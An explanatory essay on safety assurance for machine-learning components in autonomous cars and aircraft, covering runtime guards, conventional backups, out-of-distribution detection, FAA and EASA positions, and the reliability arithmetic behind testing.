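Nuclear power stations use several layers of protection. The control system runs the plant efficiently, and a second system keeps it within safe limits. If both fail, a separate system shuts the plant down. The safety case relies on the shutdown system. The other two make shutdowns rare, which is useful because shutdowns are expensive and disruptive.

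Adding a second learned system improves reliability less than it may appear to, because both systems can fail on the same case. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 10,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters. But if one encounter in 100,000 is so strange that both miss the person, they will fail together about 1,000 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, and they doubt that any test set would have included this. They also argue that proving two systems fail independently is as infeasible as proving high reliability by testing.

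### When a guard has to recognise pedestrians

Bloomfield and Rushby raise a serious objection to their own proposal. A guard can easily check that a planned manoeuvre would keep the car a metre away from every pedestrian, but it needs the pedestrians' positions first. If it gets them from the same neural network that the rest of the car uses, it can't protect anyone the network has missed. If it uses a second network, engineers have to assure that one too.

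A guard without machine learning might brake whenever radar detects something solid ahead. Engineers can assure such a guard, but it can't tell a cardboard box from a child, and it may brake hard for both. It also covers only part of the problem. One American study of accidents with human drivers sorted them into 37 categories, and emergency braking is not a remedy for all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, including these:

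| Arrangement | Their assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Learned perception and control, with no guard | Not assured |
| A guard that uses the same learned perception | Not assured, because it shares the perception system's mistakes |
| A guard that uses the combined output of two different perception systems | Weakly assured |
| A conventional backup that does not need machine learning to perceive | Assured, but its interventions may be crude and too frequent |
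| The last two together | Assured by the backup, which should have to act less often |

In the last arrangement, the weakly assured guard might detect an unidentified object early and change lanes, so the backup wouldn't have to brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest giving the car several backups and using whichever suits the conditions. In traffic the car might rely on radar and emergency braking, and on a motorway it might scan further ahead and slow down gradually.

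A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows what can go wrong between perception and braking. An Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else or unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have helped the software classify her consistently. But it should arguably have been able to track an object moving into the car's path without classifying it.

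### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of guard checks whether an input is too unfamiliar for the model to handle. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that a model can face three kinds of trouble, using a system that reads traffic signs in Europe:

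- A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, so nobody intended the system to read it.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data contains too few examples for the model to learn it.
- The model fails to learn a sign because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

The third case matters most for the slogan because the learning algorithm causes the gap. A filter that only compares new images with the training images would presumably accept this sign, since it looks familiar.

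Unfamiliar inputs can also come from faults elsewhere in the system. Hodge and colleagues mention a camera that starts to blur, a loose mounting that vibrates, and a program that gives the temperature in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit. No training dataset can show whether a bolt will work loose in five years, so engineers have to monitor the system throughout its life.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose a car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A filter that catches 95% of those images and wrongly rejects 1% of the others will catch between three and four unfamiliar images an hour and reject about 360 ordinary ones. A car that braked at every alarm would be impossible to drive. Engineers could require several alarms in a row, but then the car would react later.

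*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, presents a safety argument for an imaginary system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after landing. Three cameras feed three neural networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A filter in front of each network rejects unfamiliar images. As a second check, the flight management system compares the three estimates and reports a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

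The comparison is necessary because a network can also give a wrong result for an ordinary image that passes the filter. Paul and colleagues accept that requirements on the network can't prevent this, so a later part of the system has to detect the error. They also want engineers to verify the network twice, once after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable stand-in.

The comparison can help only if the networks make different mistakes. The publicly available network in the example was trained on about 179,000 simulated images, and its test error was four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. If all three networks had the same weakness in the dark, they could agree on a wrong position, and the system would not report a failure.

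A second FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also considers run-time checks and plans for what an aircraft should do when something goes wrong. It concludes that aviation needs new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### Why the component still needs its own evidence

Engineers still need evidence about a learned component that has a guard, because they need to know how often the guard will have to act. Suppose the target is one accident per billion hours, and the guard fails once in every 100,000 times that it has to act. The component can then need the guard at most once every 10,000 hours. Engineers can show this with 95% confidence by running the component for about 30,000 hours without an intervention, which 100 test cars could do in 300 hours each. A good guard therefore lets them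 replace an impossible test of the component with a feasible one. But the calculation holds only if the guard is just as reliable in the situations where the component fails, and some conditions, such as heavy rain, could affect both.

This is also a good reason for the University of York's practice of giving each learned component its own safety requirements and independent tests. If a component fails these tests, developers using Hodge and colleagues' method collect more data or revise the requirements, so they can deal with a weakness before the system has to rely on a guard.

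Regulators have taken a similar position. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower standard for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. The FAA took the same view of a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA could treat it as a low-risk trial because the pilot can ignore its advice, but Collins still had to describe the network's design, intended conditions of use, training data, training process, and test results.

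Evidence about a component in isolation isn't enough either. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can check whether the installed model still matches the trained one only after integrating it into the larger system. With Anthropic's routing bug, for example, every server could have passed its own tests while requests kept going to the wrong one.

### Choosing tasks that engineers can specify

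Goodloe's advice to prefer tasks with precise specifications applies to guards as well as to models. A program can check whether an aircraft has left a defined area, but not whether a classifier was right to call something a bluebird. Sometimes engineers can specify what the whole system must do to be safe, such as stay within that area, even if they can't specify the learned component.

Some uses of machine learning fit this advice well. Goodloe suggests that a neural network might manage an aircraft's fuel with much less computing power than conventional software. The Collins network also replaces a slower algorithm. In such cases engineers already know how to solve the problem conventionally, so they can compare the network's answers with the older program's.

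Following this advice strictly would rule out pedestrian detection, and Goodloe acknowledges that machine learning is most useful for perception, because no conventional method works well there. Engineers can sometimes change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles if it shares the road with them. On an isolated track, it wouldn't need a sophisticated perception system.
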